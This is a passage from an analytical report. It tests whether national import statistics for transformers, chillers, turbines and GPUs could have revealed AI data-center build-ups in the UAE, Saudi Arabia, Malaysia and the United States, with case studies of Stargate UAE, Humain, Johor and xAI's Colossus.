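Mirror data could fill the years after 2023, but assembling them takes some work. The five largest exporters of large transformers (China, South Korea, Turkey, Germany and Italy) accounted for only 52% of world trade in that equipment in 2022, so a series built on those five could miss a lot of shipments. World Trade Atlas displays a database in which the French research centre CEPII has reconciled importers' and exporters' figures, but the database's latest year is 2024. A proper test needs monthly data on exports to the UAE from at least a dozen countries, covering all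 four core codes from 2018 to the present.

### War, shipping and the plan to scatter the campus

The Iran war has changed the campus and the trade routes that supply it. According to the September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, the later phases will probably become a network of data centers across the UAE. Officials are considering putting some of them underground and the most sensitive inside mountains. The first phase would stay where it is, with added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and Reuters couldn't establish how close the government was to a decision.

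Scattering the campus would make it much harder to watch from above. An analyst counting cooling units on one 26-square-kilometre site would instead have to find many smaller sites, some with little visible above ground. Public directories have also become less helpful. Baxtel's *Dammam Data Center Market* has withdrawn addresses and coordinates for the region because of the war, and Data Center Map now gives detailed locations only to paying clients. Stargate UAE's location, near Al Dhafra Air Base, was not public until Iran's armed forces released a map as a threat in April 2026.

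National import totals don't depend on where in the country a data hall is built. It needs roughly the same transformers and chillers in a Fujairah mountain as on a plain outside Abu Dhabi, and the imported ones cross the national border either way. Dispersal might even strengthen the import signal, since one of Reuters' sources expected the new design to include extra backup power and cooling.

This advantage has limits. If the developers spread construction over more years, less equipment arrives in each one. Very small sites would also shift imports to a different code, because a site that draws less than about 9.5 megawatts can use a single transformer below 10,000 kVA. That transformer falls under the medium code, and Emirati factories may be able to supply it. To avoid the large-transformer code, G42 would have to divide a gigawatt of facility power among more than a hundred sites,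 which seems a large burden to accept just to stay out of one trade statistic.

The disruption to shipping is a bigger problem for the test. MEED's editor wrote in November 2026, after eight months of conflict, that much still depended on when the Strait of Hormuz reopened. Ships have to pass through the strait to reach Abu Dhabi's main ports. The Fujairah terminal lies outside the strait and has handled 528-tonne turbines, so heavy equipment can still reach the country by sea. Other cargo may land in Oman and continue by road.

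Because of a closed shipping lane, some exporters will record Oman as the destination of goods bound for the UAE. Mirror data would then show a surge in Oman, one of the obvious negative controls, and a shortfall in the UAE. The tester would count a false alarm in Oman and a miss in the UAE. Kuwait is no better as a control for 2026, since the International Monetary Fund expects its economy to shrink by 16.7%.

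The war may also hide a cluster by reducing other imports. FRED's *International Merchandise Trade Statistics* (2026) shows total Saudi imports falling 28%, from $21.4 billion in February 2026 to $15.4 billion in March. If Emirati imports of large transformers fell by the same proportion for a year, the drop would be about $40 million, more than the first two Stargate buildings were likely to add. A rule with a peacetime baseline would then miss the buildings, because transformer imports would be down overall. A rebound could cause a false positive, because the government is spending heavily. MEED counts 35% more contract awards in Abu Dhabi than a year earlier, and some of those projects will need substations.

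### Humain and the noise in Saudi imports

Saudi Arabia's largest AI builder is Humain, which is owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Fast Company Middle East's *Saudi Arabia's Humain begins building first AI data centers* describes sites in Riyadh and Dammam that are due in the second quarter of 2026, with up to 100 megawatts each at first. Semafor's *PIF's AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity* reported in August 2025 that Humain had secured the power for one 100-megawatt site. Humain had broken ground on both sites by 19 November, according to TMTPost (2025).

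*Humain Acquires 211 Plots in Saudi Arabia for Data Center Development* (Oladimeji, 2026) reported in March that workers were installing racks of Qualcomm chips at one Humain site. That implies that power and cooling equipment was already there or soon to arrive, but none of these reports confirms that either site has started up. The only date available for energisation is therefore a target, as it is for Stargate UAE.

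The larger projects are mostly plans:

| Build | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Riyadh and Dammam | Up to 100 MW each | Under construction by November 2025; start-up unconfirmed |
| AMD chips for Humain | 500 MW over five years | Agreement reported in November 2025 |
| Data center with xAI | Not settled here | Framework agreement, 19 November 2025 |
| Al-Saad campus, 130 km east of Riyadh | 6 GW in six plots | Planned as of May 2026 |

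The xAI entry comes from Parvathy S's *HUMAIN & xAI Partner to Develop Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2026), and the Al-Saad entry from MEED Projects' *Humain* (2026). The rows may overlap, because Humain could put AMD's chips or xAI's data center on one of the other sites. S&P Global's *Saudi Arabia data center market* puts Humain's plans at 6.6 gigawatts by 2034. Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (September 2026) reports that Humain says its plan for more than six gigawatts is on schedule despite the war.

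For now, the only Saudi cluster to test is the first 200 megawatts, and the equipment for it is small compared with what the country normally imports. The statistics page *Saudi Arabia* gives imports of large transformers as $290 million in 2017, $95 million in 2018 and $168 million in 2019. OEC gives $152 million for 2022. Between 2017 and 2019, imports fell by two-thirds and then rose by 78%, although the country had no large AI cluster.

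Imports over these four years average $176 million a year, with a standard deviation of $82 million, so an alarm set at two standard deviations would go off only if imports rose $164 million above the average. If the 200 megawatts is IT power, Humain's first sites would add $32 million, the same as Stargate's, or 0.4 standard deviations. The smallest build the alarm could detect is about 1,450 megawatts of facility power, three times the Emirati figure. A complete one-gigawatt plot at Al-Saad would add $159 million, just below the threshold, even if every transformer arrived in the same year.

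Equipment imports for ordinary grid expansion could be enough to hide those for the first sites. Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues found that Saudi data centers used 2.8 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 0.85% of the country's electricity, which implies average national demand of about 38 gigawatts. If demand grew by 2% a year, a hypothetical rate, it would rise by about 750 megawatts annually, nearly three times what Humain's two sites would draw.

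New power plants add more noise to the import data. Saudi Arabia bought $1.03 billion of solar panels, $1.71 billion of lithium-ion batteries and $148 million of wind generators from China in 2025, according to Wroclaw University of Economics and Business. At an assumed ten cents per watt, the panels alone come to about ten gigawatts. Connecting them to the grid would take roughly twenty times the transformer capacity of Humain's first sites.

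The same table contains the only Saudi figure that looks like a signal. In 2025 China supplied $98 million of Saudi Arabia's imported dry-type transformers above 500 kVA. That was 85% of the total, which implies imports of about $116 million, up from $23 million in 2019. This is the right kind of equipment for a data center, and it arrived in the right year. However, on the central estimate, Humain's hall transformers would account for only about $32 million of the $93 million increase, even if all of them were dry-type. Ordinary large buildings use them too, and higher prices probably explain some of the rise. Without figures for 2020 to 2024, it is unclear whether the increase came suddenly in 2025 or gradually over six years. Finding those five figures would be the quickest way to improve the Saudi test.

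District cooling could look more like a data center in import data than a power plant does. A district cooling plant chills water for a whole neighbourhood, so it needs both large chillers and a strong grid connection. That combination had seemed more informative than either item alone. But a data center draws more than a megawatt of electricity for each megawatt of heat it removes, while a cooling plant of ordinary efficiency needs perhaps a quarter of a megawatt. A surge in chiller imports with little rise in transformer imports would therefore suggest district cooling. This check requires data on Saudi imports under 8418.69 and a dated list of cooling projects.

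Local manufacture could also reduce the imports that a tester would look for. The central estimate assumes that foreign factories supply 80% of the transformers. If they supplied only half, Humain's expected imports of large transformers would fall from $32 million to $20 million. A tester would need production figures from Saudi manufacturers to choose between these shares.

Mirror data for Saudi Arabia have to include exports from the UAE, which was its third-largest supplier under heading 8504 in 2022, with $164 million according to OEC. Some of that equipment probably came from Europe or Asia first, so the original exporters may have recorded it as a sale to the UAE, and it would then look like equipment for Stargate.

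Saudi figures have one clear advantage over the UAE's in that they appear sooner. Saudi product figures for 2025 were available when the UAE's still ended in 2023, and FRED had the Saudi import total for March 2026 by 15 June, 11 weeks after the month ended. If monthly figures for each code came out as quickly, an analyst could have seen a December 2025 delivery in mid-March 2026, between two weeks and three months before Humain's target.

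### Verdicts by country and equipment

These verdicts apply to the first 200 megawatts in each country, unless the table gives another size.

| Country and equipment | Verdict | Missing data |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, large transformers | Probable miss; doubtful even for 1 GW, given Fujairah F3 | Imports for 2020–2022 and from 2024; monthly mirror data |
| UAE, hall transformers | Probable miss, because local factories can supply them | Local production; contents of imported modules |
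| UAE, turbines | Al Dhafra probably visible under the right code, but later than contract news and hard to tell from Fujairah F3 | Italian exports by month and weight; arrival dates |
| UAE, chillers | Untested | Any series for 8418.69; type of cooling at Stargate |
| Saudi Arabia, large transformers | Probable miss; borderline for 1 GW in one year | Imports for 2020, 2021 and from 2023 |
| Saudi Arabia, hall transformers | Dry-type imports rose about fivefold from 2019 to 2025, cause unknown | Dry-type imports for 2020–2024; recent medium-transformer imports |
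| Saudi Arabia, turbines | Untested | Imports under 8411.82 and 8502.39; power source for each Humain site |
| Saudi Arabia, chillers | Untested | Imports under 8418.69; dates of district cooling projects |

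## The test on Malaysia

Malaysia is a test of whether imports can reveal a build-up spread across many sites rather than one giant campus, where no single delivery is likely to stand out. Its newest data centers cluster in Johor, the state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and resumed only in 2022. Companies including GDS of China, Princeton Digital Group of Singapore and AirTrunk of Australia have built in Johor since. Their sites are medium-sized by AI standards, up to a few hundred megawatts each, and open in phases.

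The data are also quicker than in the Gulf. Malaysia's statistics office publishes each month's trade about three weeks after the month ends.

### How many megawatts the chips could fill

A full test needs a dated row for every phase in Johor, like the one for Ajman. Until someone compiles those rows, chip imports give a rough idea of the pace. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives Taiwanese government figures for exports to Malaysia of GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion for servers and networking per gigawatt of IT power converts them to megawatts:

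| Period | GPU imports | IT power they could fill | Facility power, at an overhead of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $4.88 billion | 188 MW | 263 MW |
| January to April 2025 | $6.45 billion | 248 MW | 347 MW |
| April 2025 alone | $2.74 billion | 105 MW | 148 MW |

These megawatt estimates are too high if some of the chips left Malaysia again, and too low if the dollar figures cover only the chips, because $26 billion also pays for the rest of the server and the network. The estimates also leave out ordinary cloud data centers with few GPUs. TrendForce took the dollar figures from a news site, which had taken them from a post on X. Still, the figures suggest that Malaysia received more AI hardware in the first four months of 2025 than in all of 2024.

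### What drove the surge in April 2025

In April 2025, Malaysia imported RM23.6 billion of capital goods (machines and equipment that businesses use, from servers to aircraft), up 114% from RM11.0 billion a year earlier. The figures come from the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin April 2025* (2025). Imports of capital goods were low in April 2024, which exaggerates the rise. The April 2025 figure was 51% above the monthly average for January to March 2025.

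The next table compares April with other months. It also uses the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Monthly External Trade Statistics* (2024), its *Malaysia External Trade Statistics* (2025) for October, and its *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin December 2025* (2026). The October 2024 value is calculated backward from the year-on-year growth rate for October 2025.

| Month | Capital goods imports, RM billion | Change on a year earlier |
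|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 11.0 | |
| October 2024 | 12.3 | |
| December 2024 | 17.4 | +41.5% |
| March 2025 | 13.0 | |
| April 2025 | 23.6 | +114.1% |
| October 2025 | 18.7 | +51.9% |
| December 2025 | 15.3 | −11.8% |

The four months before April 2025 in this table average RM13.4 billion, with a standard deviation of RM2.8 billion. April's standard score is 3.7, above the monthly threshold of 2.75. Four months are far too few for a proper baseline, but April would probably set off an alarm with a longer baseline too.

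The alarm would have been about electronics. Comparing April 2025 with April 2024:

| Imports | Change, RM billion | Change, % |
|---|---|---|
| All goods | +21.4 | +20.0 |
| Electrical and electronic products | +21.5 | +65.1 |
| Machinery, equipment and parts | +1.6 | +17.6 |
| From the United States | +9.7 | +111.8 |
| From Taiwan | +6.8 | +101.7 |
| From China | +5.1 | +20.6 |

Electronics account for the entire net rise, because falls in fuel and other goods cancelled out the increases elsewhere. The United States contributed more to the rise than Taiwan did, and nearly all of its contribution came from electronics, which more than quadrupled.

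Malaysia's import records don't match Taiwan's export records very well. At about 4.4 ringgit to the dollar, Taiwan's $2.74 billion of GPU exports to Malaysia is RM12 billion. Malaysia recorded only RM13.6 billion of imports from Taiwan that month, which would leave RM1.5 billion for everything else. That is hard to believe, because Taiwan also sells Malaysia many ordinary chips and components. Bernama (2025) quotes an official who says integrated circuits, components, computer parts and servers make up most of the trade between the two countries. Malaysian customs may have recorded some of the Taiwanese shipments under another country of origin, perhaps the United States, and others may have arrived in May. Adding Taiwan's GPU exports to Malaysia's electronics imports from the United States could therefore count the same servers twice.

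### Whether power and cooling equipment came first

Transformers and chillers should arrive months before the servers, so a useful warning would have been a rise in their imports in late 2024 or early 2025. The broad import categories show little sign of such a rise. In the first quarter of 2025, machinery imports were 10% higher than a year earlier, while electronics imports were already up 25%. Machinery imports then jumped in April, the same month as computer imports. But nearly half of the April rise in machinery (RM0.75 billion) seems to be equipment specialised for particular industries, such as factory tools, and that group wouldn't normally include chillers. Transformers are probably in the electronics category, which is too large for a change of a few million ringgit to be noticeable.

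Narrower series are better, and one of the supporting codes has monthly figures. CEIC's *Malaysia Imports* covers circuit breakers below 72.5 kilovolts, which went from RM11.4 million in January 2025 to RM22.6 million in February and back to RM11.5 million in March. The record is RM31.7 million, in September 2022. One high month followed by an ordinary one is what a few large orders look like, and there is no build-up before April. (In the same February, Malaysia imported RM1.7 billion of large aircraft, 75 times the value of the breakers. Aircraft count as capital goods too, which is a good reason not to run an alarm on that total.)

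Malaysia's imports under heading 8504, a broad category that includes transformers, were RM10.2 million (1.3%) higher in October 2024 than in October 2023, according to OEC. If the halls that took the early 2025 chips received their transformers on the invented schedule used earlier, 12 to 7 months before energisation, October 2024 should have been one of the busy months for transformer imports.

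Here is how the two signals compare:

| | Servers and GPUs | Power and cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Size against baseline | Computers from Taiwan in March 2025: 15 times March 2024. GPUs in April: nearly 7 times the 2024 monthly average | Heading 8504 in October 2024: up 1.3% in ringgit. Breakers in March 2025: 1.5 times their median since 2000 |
| First clear rise | March 2025 at the latest | None in the available months |
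| April 2025 figures readable | 12 May | 20 May for broad groups; product tables by late June |

The computer figures come from heading 8471, which covers cheap laptops as well as Nvidia's AI servers, and the Taiwanese agency that publishes them doesn't break them down further. Laptops could account for a 20% rise, but they probably don't explain a 15-fold rise in a year. Taiwan's exporters also had a record half-year across much of the region, which Taipei Times (2025) attributes to servers, graphics cards and chips, and to companies moving their supply chains out of China.

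Most of the difference comes from the size of the signal relative to the baseline. The baselines were similar, as Taiwan sold Malaysia $161 million of computers in March 2024 and Malaysia's imports under 8504 averaged about $160 million a month in 2022 and 2023. But a megawatt of IT power should add about $26 million to the computer sales and, on the central estimate, only $0.3 million to the 8504 imports, so the signal from servers is about 80 times as strong.

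Taiwan's figures give little advance notice. The April figures were available by 12 May, only eight days before Malaysia's own release, and the servers might have been in the racks by then. Transformers for the same halls could have given half a year's notice or more, but Malaysia's power equipment wasn't visible in the available figures.

### Other explanations for the surge

Malaysia's imports of capital goods more than doubled in April, and that figure already excludes re-exports. The department's end-use categories for the month add up to exactly RM94.8 billion, which is its total for retained imports (imports minus re-exports). The exclusion matters because Malaysia is a large exporter of electronics, so the increase could otherwise have come from goods that were only passing through. Re-exports grew by RM10.6 billion that month, equal to half of the rise in total imports.

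That subtraction misses some equipment that leaves Malaysia. Servers that arrived in April and left in June would still count as retained in April, and a smuggler wouldn't declare a re-export. At the time, Singapore was investigating servers, believed to contain banned Nvidia chips, that had allegedly gone from there to Malaysia, with China as the suspected destination. The subtraction also misses components that Malaysian factories build into new machines, because those leave as domestic exports. Electronics exports to the United States rose by RM4.8 billion in April.

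Evidence that much of the equipment stayed came three months later. The Department of Statistics Malaysia (2025) found that investment in machinery and equipment grew by 16.6% in the second quarter, and attributed this to spending on information and communication technology. In The Star's *Malaysia's current account surplus to remain in surplus this year* (2025), the central bank's governor linked a sharp rise in capital imports to data center investments. But 16.6% is far smaller than 114%. Some of that gap comes from averaging April with two calmer months, and some may come from hardware that didn't stay.

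A second explanation is stockpiling. New American chip controls were due on 15 May, and Tom's Hardware carried a comment that the surge might come from buyers rushing to import chips before then. The following months fit this quite well. Growth in total imports fell to 6.6% in May, 1.2% in June and 0.6% in July, then imports shrank by 5.9% in August, according to the monthly summaries in the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics*. If buyers did rush, some chips probably waited in storage for unfinished halls, and the April peak overstates how much computing was about to start. Stockpiling can't explain everything, since capital goods imports surged again in October and electronics imports reached a record RM56.9 billion in November, according to CEIC.

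The semiconductor industry could also explain the rise in capital goods imports, but the trade data give this explanation limited support. Malaysia packages and tests chips for the rest of the world, and RinggitPlus' *BNM* reports that the central bank cited capital imports for both electronics and data centers. But unfinished chips and other factory inputs count as intermediate goods, and retained imports of those fell by 1.7% in April. Chip-making tools are capital goods, but imports of specialised machinery, the group that includes them, grew by only RM0.75 billion, 6% of the rise in capital goods. The industry is a bigger problem for later tests, because a baseline that includes a semiconductor boom will be much noisier. Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia's trade reaches historic RM1.12tril in January-April* (2026) reports that the country's trade promotion agency credits a global semiconductor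 boom for a 32% rise in electronics exports.

Solar farms and grid projects can't explain April's surge either. Most of their imported equipment would come from China, and imports of Chinese electronics of every kind grew by RM3.2 billion, 15% of the total increase in electronics imports. Even if all of that growth were solar panels and switchgear, most of the surge would remain unexplained.

They are a much better explanation for anything that appears under the transformer codes. According to Trading Economics, China sold Malaysia $1.19 billion of goods under code 8504 in 2024, which could include solar inverters and substation transformers.

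Local production has the opposite effect, hiding demand from the import figures. According to OEC, Malaysia exported $1.86 billion under heading 8504 in 2022, nearly as much as the $1.9 billion it imported, which suggests substantial local production. This doesn't prove that Malaysian factories could equip a data center. Much of the heading covers electronics, and one of the leading shippers to the United States in 2023 was Tesla, which probably wasn't exporting substation transformers. As in Saudi Arabia, a tester would need local makers' output by equipment size.

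### Expected and actual imports in 2024

Malaysia imported enough chips from January to April 2025 to fill data halls with 347 megawatts of facility power. Most of the transformers and many of the chillers for those halls should have entered the country during 2024. The "expected" column in the table below uses the central estimates.

| HS code | Expected extra imports | Actual figures |
|---|---|---|
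| 8504.23, large transformers | $39 million | 2024 missing; $50 million in all of 2019 |
| 8504.22 and 8504.34, hall transformers | $39 million | Missing |
| 8504, whole heading | $79 million, or $7–13 million in a busy month | October 2024: up RM10.2 million on the year before |
| 8418.69, chillers | $110 million | Missing |

Only the third row allows a comparison, and the result depends on the currency because the ringgit strengthened from about 4.75 to the dollar in October 2023 to about 4.30 a year later. In ringgit, imports rose by RM10.2 million, or about $2 million, well short of what the halls should have added. If each month is converted to dollars at its own rate, imports rose 12%, from $160 million to $179 million. That $19 million increase is more than the halls should have added.

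The dollar figures are probably closer to the truth, because few foreign suppliers price transformers in ringgit. In dollars, the apparent miss becomes a rise of about the right size. But a comparison of two single months is very weak evidence, and one order of solar inverters could account for the whole rise. The choice of currency didn't matter in the earlier examples, because the Gulf currencies are pegged to the dollar. For Malaysia, the tester should choose the currency before looking at the results.

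The first row is the most promising. Malaysia imported $49.8 million of large transformers in 2019, according to the unsigned statistics page *Malaysia*, compared with $123 million for the UAE and $168 million for Saudi Arabia. A cluster should be easier to see against this smaller baseline. If Malaysian imports vary from year to year in the same proportion as Emirati imports, the smallest detectable build would be about 160 megawatts in a year. If they vary in the same proportion as Saudi imports, it would be about 410 megawatts. The 347 megawatts lies between the two.

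So imports under code 8504.23 might well have shown the Johor build-up in 2024, several months before the servers did. The data to check this should exist, since Malaysia reports monthly. Malaysia's annual imports under 8504.23 from 2020 to 2025 would be the most valuable of the figures missing for the three countries so far, because the outcome of this test is still uncertain.

### A national build-up, but no single site

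Malaysia's imports did show that a national build-up was under way. The evidence was strong by 12 May 2025, came from two countries' customs records, and pointed to the right kind of goods. But it came from servers, and the proposals would need the equipment basket if a state smuggled its chips. The claim is unproven for that basket, because the only evidence is one transformer comparison that changes with the exchange rate and one series of circuit breakers that shows no trend. The server figures also did not give early warning by the strictest standard, since Johor's data center boom was already public knowledge.

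None of the import series revealed a particular site. April's GPUs could fill one 148-megawatt campus or five small buildings with different owners, and the national total would be the same. A single 50-megawatt phase would be even harder to detect from transformer imports. The central estimate is that it adds $11 million, which would be about 1% of normal monthly imports under code 8504 if spread over six months.

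State-level figures narrow the search only partly. Malaysia publishes trade by state, but DayakDaily's *Pulau Pinang, Selangor, Johor, KL, Sarawak dominate 84.3 pct* (2026) covered the 2025 edition only in June 2026, more than a year after the April surge. The department's monthly volumes include a more timely table, sorted by where goods enter and leave the country. Servers usually travel by air, so a rack bound for Johor may count as an import through Kuala Lumpur's airport, but a 200-tonne transformer is more likely to land at the nearest suitable port. A monthly series of large transformers entering through Johor's ports would therefore be the best official clue to location, although it would only narrow the search to a state with dozens of data center buildings.

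## The test on the United States

Of the four countries, the United States is the hardest place to spot a single cluster, because it buys so much electrical equipment and has so many data centers under construction at once. It also has the most detailed records. Its import statistics use ten-digit codes, and its ship manifests often name the recipient. The two kinds of record need separate tests.

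### Waugh's measure of the boom

Waugh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, wanted to measure how much of America's trade is connected with AI. He had a language model sort 18,364 ten-digit product codes by their relevance to building and running AI infrastructure, using information about the industries behind each product. The model rated 645 of them, or 3.5%, as highly relevant. Computer hardware makes up about half the trade under those codes, and most of the rest is electrical, networking and cooling equipment. The codes also cover some materials that few people would associate with AI, such as refined copper.

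Imports of the highly relevant goods were 73% higher in 2025 than in 2023, while other imports rose by about 3%. *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026), the bank's summary of the study, reports that by January 2026 imports of highly relevant goods were 111% above their 2023 monthly average and imports of goods of low relevance were 14% below theirs. Conversable Economist's *How AI Boosts International Trade* (2026) describes Waugh's chart, in which the two groups move together from 2022 and separate in early 2024.

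Tariffs, rather than demand for AI, may explain part of the gap in 2025. They rose sharply that year, but exemptions covered about 69% of AI-related imports. By the end of the year, AI-related imports faced an effective tariff rate of 4.5%, compared with 12.1% for other imports. Tariffs probably held back the comparison group, which makes the AI group look stronger. The gap began in 2024, before these tariff increases, so 2024 is the better year for a test.

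The dollar total is less certain than the growth rates. Horwich gives $379 billion for 2025, but Waugh puts AI-related goods at 23% of American imports that year, up from 15% in 2023. Figures from the Coalition for a Prosperous America imply total goods imports of about $3.5 trillion, which would make Waugh's share roughly $800 billion.

The $379 billion is probably the total for 2023. Bove (2026), in *The AI boom is single-handedly carrying the U.S. import market*, gives AI imports of $265 billion and AI exports of $71 billion. The difference, $194 billion, is exactly what Waugh estimates the boom added to the trade deficit. The $265 billion therefore looks like the *extra* imports, beyond what these goods would have reached if they had grown as slowly as everything else. Starting from $379 billion, growth of 72.6% instead of 2.5% adds almost exactly $265 billion.

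On this reading, AI-related imports came to about $654 billion in 2025, or 19% of all goods imports, which is still below Waugh's 23%. The remaining gap might disappear if his figure is a share of a smaller total, such as one that excludes the goods his model rated as medium.

### Could someone have chosen this basket in 2023?

Using Waugh's 2026 classification in a backtest risks the look-ahead bias already mentioned. He checked his results by varying the wording of the prompt and by matching products to AI with a coarser method that used no language model. Both checks gave similar results. He also had the model explain each of its 18,364 decisions, so readers can look for bad ones.

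The reworded prompts show that the finding doesn't depend on one phrasing. They don't remove hindsight, because the answers of a model trained on the news will reflect it however the question is worded. Using several models wouldn't remove it either. *PLAID* (Brockhaus, Hinz and Iodice, 2026), a database of product characteristics, classifies each six-digit product by the majority vote of four models. That should cancel out errors specific to one model, but all four may have been trained on news of the transformer shortage. The coarser matching is more reassuring, provided that its criteria didn't come from news of the boom.

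The parallel trends before 2024 are weaker evidence than they appear, because if the model had picked codes whose imports later rose sharply for that very reason, those imports would still have followed an ordinary trend in 2022 and 2023.

Even so, someone in 2023 could probably have written down most of the basket. According to México, ¿Cómo Vamos?'s *AI infrastructure is a North American economic security issue* (2026), four of Waugh's categories (computing hardware, electrical power, networking and cooling) account for nearly 95% of the highly relevant goods. A data center engineer would have named all four. Well before Waugh's study, *Supply Chain Edge*, from S&P Global's shipment-data service Panjiva, reported surging shipments of cooling systems, transformers and servers. The note is undated, but it presents Canada's tariffs on Chinese electric cars as news, which suggests it was written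 in the summer of 2024.

Imports of refined copper rose by 150% after 2023, and Waugh argues that a narrow list of semiconductor codes would miss products like it. That is a good reason to include copper when measuring trade, but a backtest should leave it out. Copper also goes into houses, cars and power lines, and it is unlikely that anyone looking for data centers in 2023 would have started with it. To find out which of the 645 codes depend on hindsight, a tester could repeat the sorting with a model trained only on text from before 2023.

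The tester would also have to find the month in 2024 when the gap first passed an alarm threshold. That alarm would have come after newspapers had already reported the boom.

### Transformers without the computers

Waugh's growth figures combine computers with power and cooling equipment. The Coalition, which campaigns for American producers, has published separate totals for computers and for several kinds of power equipment. The table shows its figures in billions of dollars. The server figure for 2020 is calculated from China's share of the total, and the battery figure for 2025 is what remains after subtracting the other power equipment.

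| Imports | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and other computers | 105 | 253 | 141% |
| Transformers and converters (heading 8504) | 16.1 | 35.4 | 120% |
| Switchgear (heading 8537) | 12.3 | 21.7 | 76% |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 4.8 | 20.0 | 317% |

The Coalition counts all of this as data center equipment regardless of who buys it, although many of the batteries go to the power grid and the computers include laptops. It combines cooling with chips, networking and cabling in a $328 billion group, so chillers remain untested in the United States, as in the other three countries.

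Data centers probably account for only a small share of the growth in transformer imports, even though those imports grew nearly as fast as computer imports. If the whole $148 billion rise in computer imports went into AI clusters, at $26 billion per gigawatt, it would equip 5.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 6.8 gigawatts of facility power at an overhead of 1.2. On the central estimate, clusters of that size would need $1.6 billion of imported transformers, or 8% of the $19.3 billion rise under heading 8504. The high estimate is 56%. Most of the remainder presumably went to utilities, factories and solar farms, or consists of chargers and other converters that share the heading.

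A single site would be too small to notice in these totals. The Coalition also gives a figure of $30 billion for transformer imports in 2025, without explaining how it differs from the $35.4 billion. The central estimate for a one-gigawatt cluster ($227 million) is 0.8% of the $30 billion, and the one for a 200-megawatt cluster ($45 million) is 0.15%. Imports under the heading have grown by an average of $3.9 billion a year since 2020, as much as 17 one-gigawatt clusters would add.

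The minimum detectable build depends on how much imports vary around that trend, which takes a longer series to measure. A standard deviation of 5% of the annual total is a generous assumption, since the Emirati series for large transformers varied by 19%. Even so, an alarm set at two standard deviations would need an extra $3 billion of imports, which corresponds to 13 gigawatts of new clusters in one year on the central estimate and 1.9 gigawatts on the high one. If converters make up 70% of the total and narrower codes let the tester remove them, the central figure falls to about 4 gigawatts. Reaching that would still require several of the largest clusters in the world to import their transformers in the same year.

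Sorting the imports by supplier can mislead too. China's share under heading 8504 fell from about 27% in 2020 to 10% in 2025. Over the same period, American imports from Vietnam rose by $1.4 billion and Chinese exports to Vietnam rose by $1.5 billion. The Coalition suspects that Chinese transformers are passing through Vietnam to avoid tariffs. The similar increases don't prove that Vietnam shipped the same equipment on to the United States, but a tester who counted only direct shipments from China could mistake rerouting for a fall in demand.

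### Colossus and its Chinese transformers

The one well-documented case from shipment records is Colossus, a supercomputer that Elon Musk's company xAI built in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee. Oligarch Watch's *Musk's AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* traced at least eight shipments of transformers from China to CTC Property LLC, the xAI affiliate that manages the site. The bills of lading, compiled by the data service Datamyne, list 1,069 packages weighing 2,218 tonnes and describe oil-filled transformers, some rated from 650 to 10,000 kVA and others above that. A cluster needs transformers of these sizes beside its halls and at its grid connection.

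Oligarch Watch dates the first shipment to "October of last year", which means October 2024. Its article mentions a government approval from September 2025. The Daily Beast's *Musk's AI Fortress Hides a Secret That Trump Will Hate* covered the discovery in late November 2025 and reported that the imports had been going on for at least a year.

The next table counts months from that first shipment. A positive number means that the shipment came first.

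| Date | Event | Months |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | xAI has leased the factory | −7 |
| 5 June 2024 | Public announcement | −4 |
| July 2024 | First computers switched on | −3 |
| 4 December 2024 | Announcement of expansion to at least a million GPUs | 2 |
| 7 March 2025 | xAI buys a warehouse for Colossus 2 | 5 |
| 1 May 2025 | First new substation connected | 7 |
| Autumn 2025 | Second substation due | 11 to 14 |

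Ritter and Kirk (2025) report the lease in *Former Electrolux facility to house one of the world's largest supercomputers*, and Tom's Hardware reports the start-up in *Musk's Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries*. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business association, published the two announcements in *Velocity Meets Potency* (2024) and *xAI Memphis Announces Expansion Of Supercomputer* (2024). It published the substation dates in *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) report the purchase of the warehouse in *xAI's Colossus 2*.

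The known shipments would not have revealed the original cluster in advance, because the first came three months after the computers started. The halls must have had some transformers by July 2024, so xAI either acquired them with the factory, bought them in America or imported them under a name that Oligarch Watch didn't trace.

xAI managed this early start by generating its own power. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the site was still using temporary generators while it waited for its first substation. That breaks an assumption behind the expected import schedule, which has the transformers arriving at least seven months before energisation. A developer in a hurry can switch on first and install the permanent grid connection later.

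The first shipment did come before the permanent connection. *2025 xAI Update* (2025), from the city's electricity supplier, MLGW, attributes 142 megawatts to the new substation and 8 to an existing one nearby. The shipment preceded the new substation by seven months, the shortest lead in the invented window of 7 to 12 months. The match may be a coincidence, since Oligarch Watch dates only the first of the eight shipments and doesn't connect any to a particular substation. Some later shipments could have gone to Colossus 2.

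The shipments would have added little to what was already known about the expansion. The first one came two months before the December announcement, but Musk was already predicting that Colossus would double in size within months, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk's xAI looking to lease new property in Memphis*. Any delay before Datamyne made each record available would also shorten all the positive intervals.

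The electricity supplier had better information. In May 2025, MLGW (2025) disclosed that it had discussed supplying from 260 megawatts to 1.1 gigawatts to a second xAI site. The utility requires an engineering study for any new load of 5 megawatts or more, so a data center on this scale can't connect to its grid unnoticed. However, an outside inspector sees connection requests only if the supplier shares them.

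Colossus also allows a rough check on the import estimates. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the first site at about 300 megawatts. If all 2,218 tonnes went to that site, it used 7.4 tonnes of imported transformers per megawatt, somewhat more than the 5 tonnes assumed in the earlier example of a weight-based alarm. The true figure could be lower if some of the equipment went to Colossus 2, or higher if xAI also bought transformers elsewhere.

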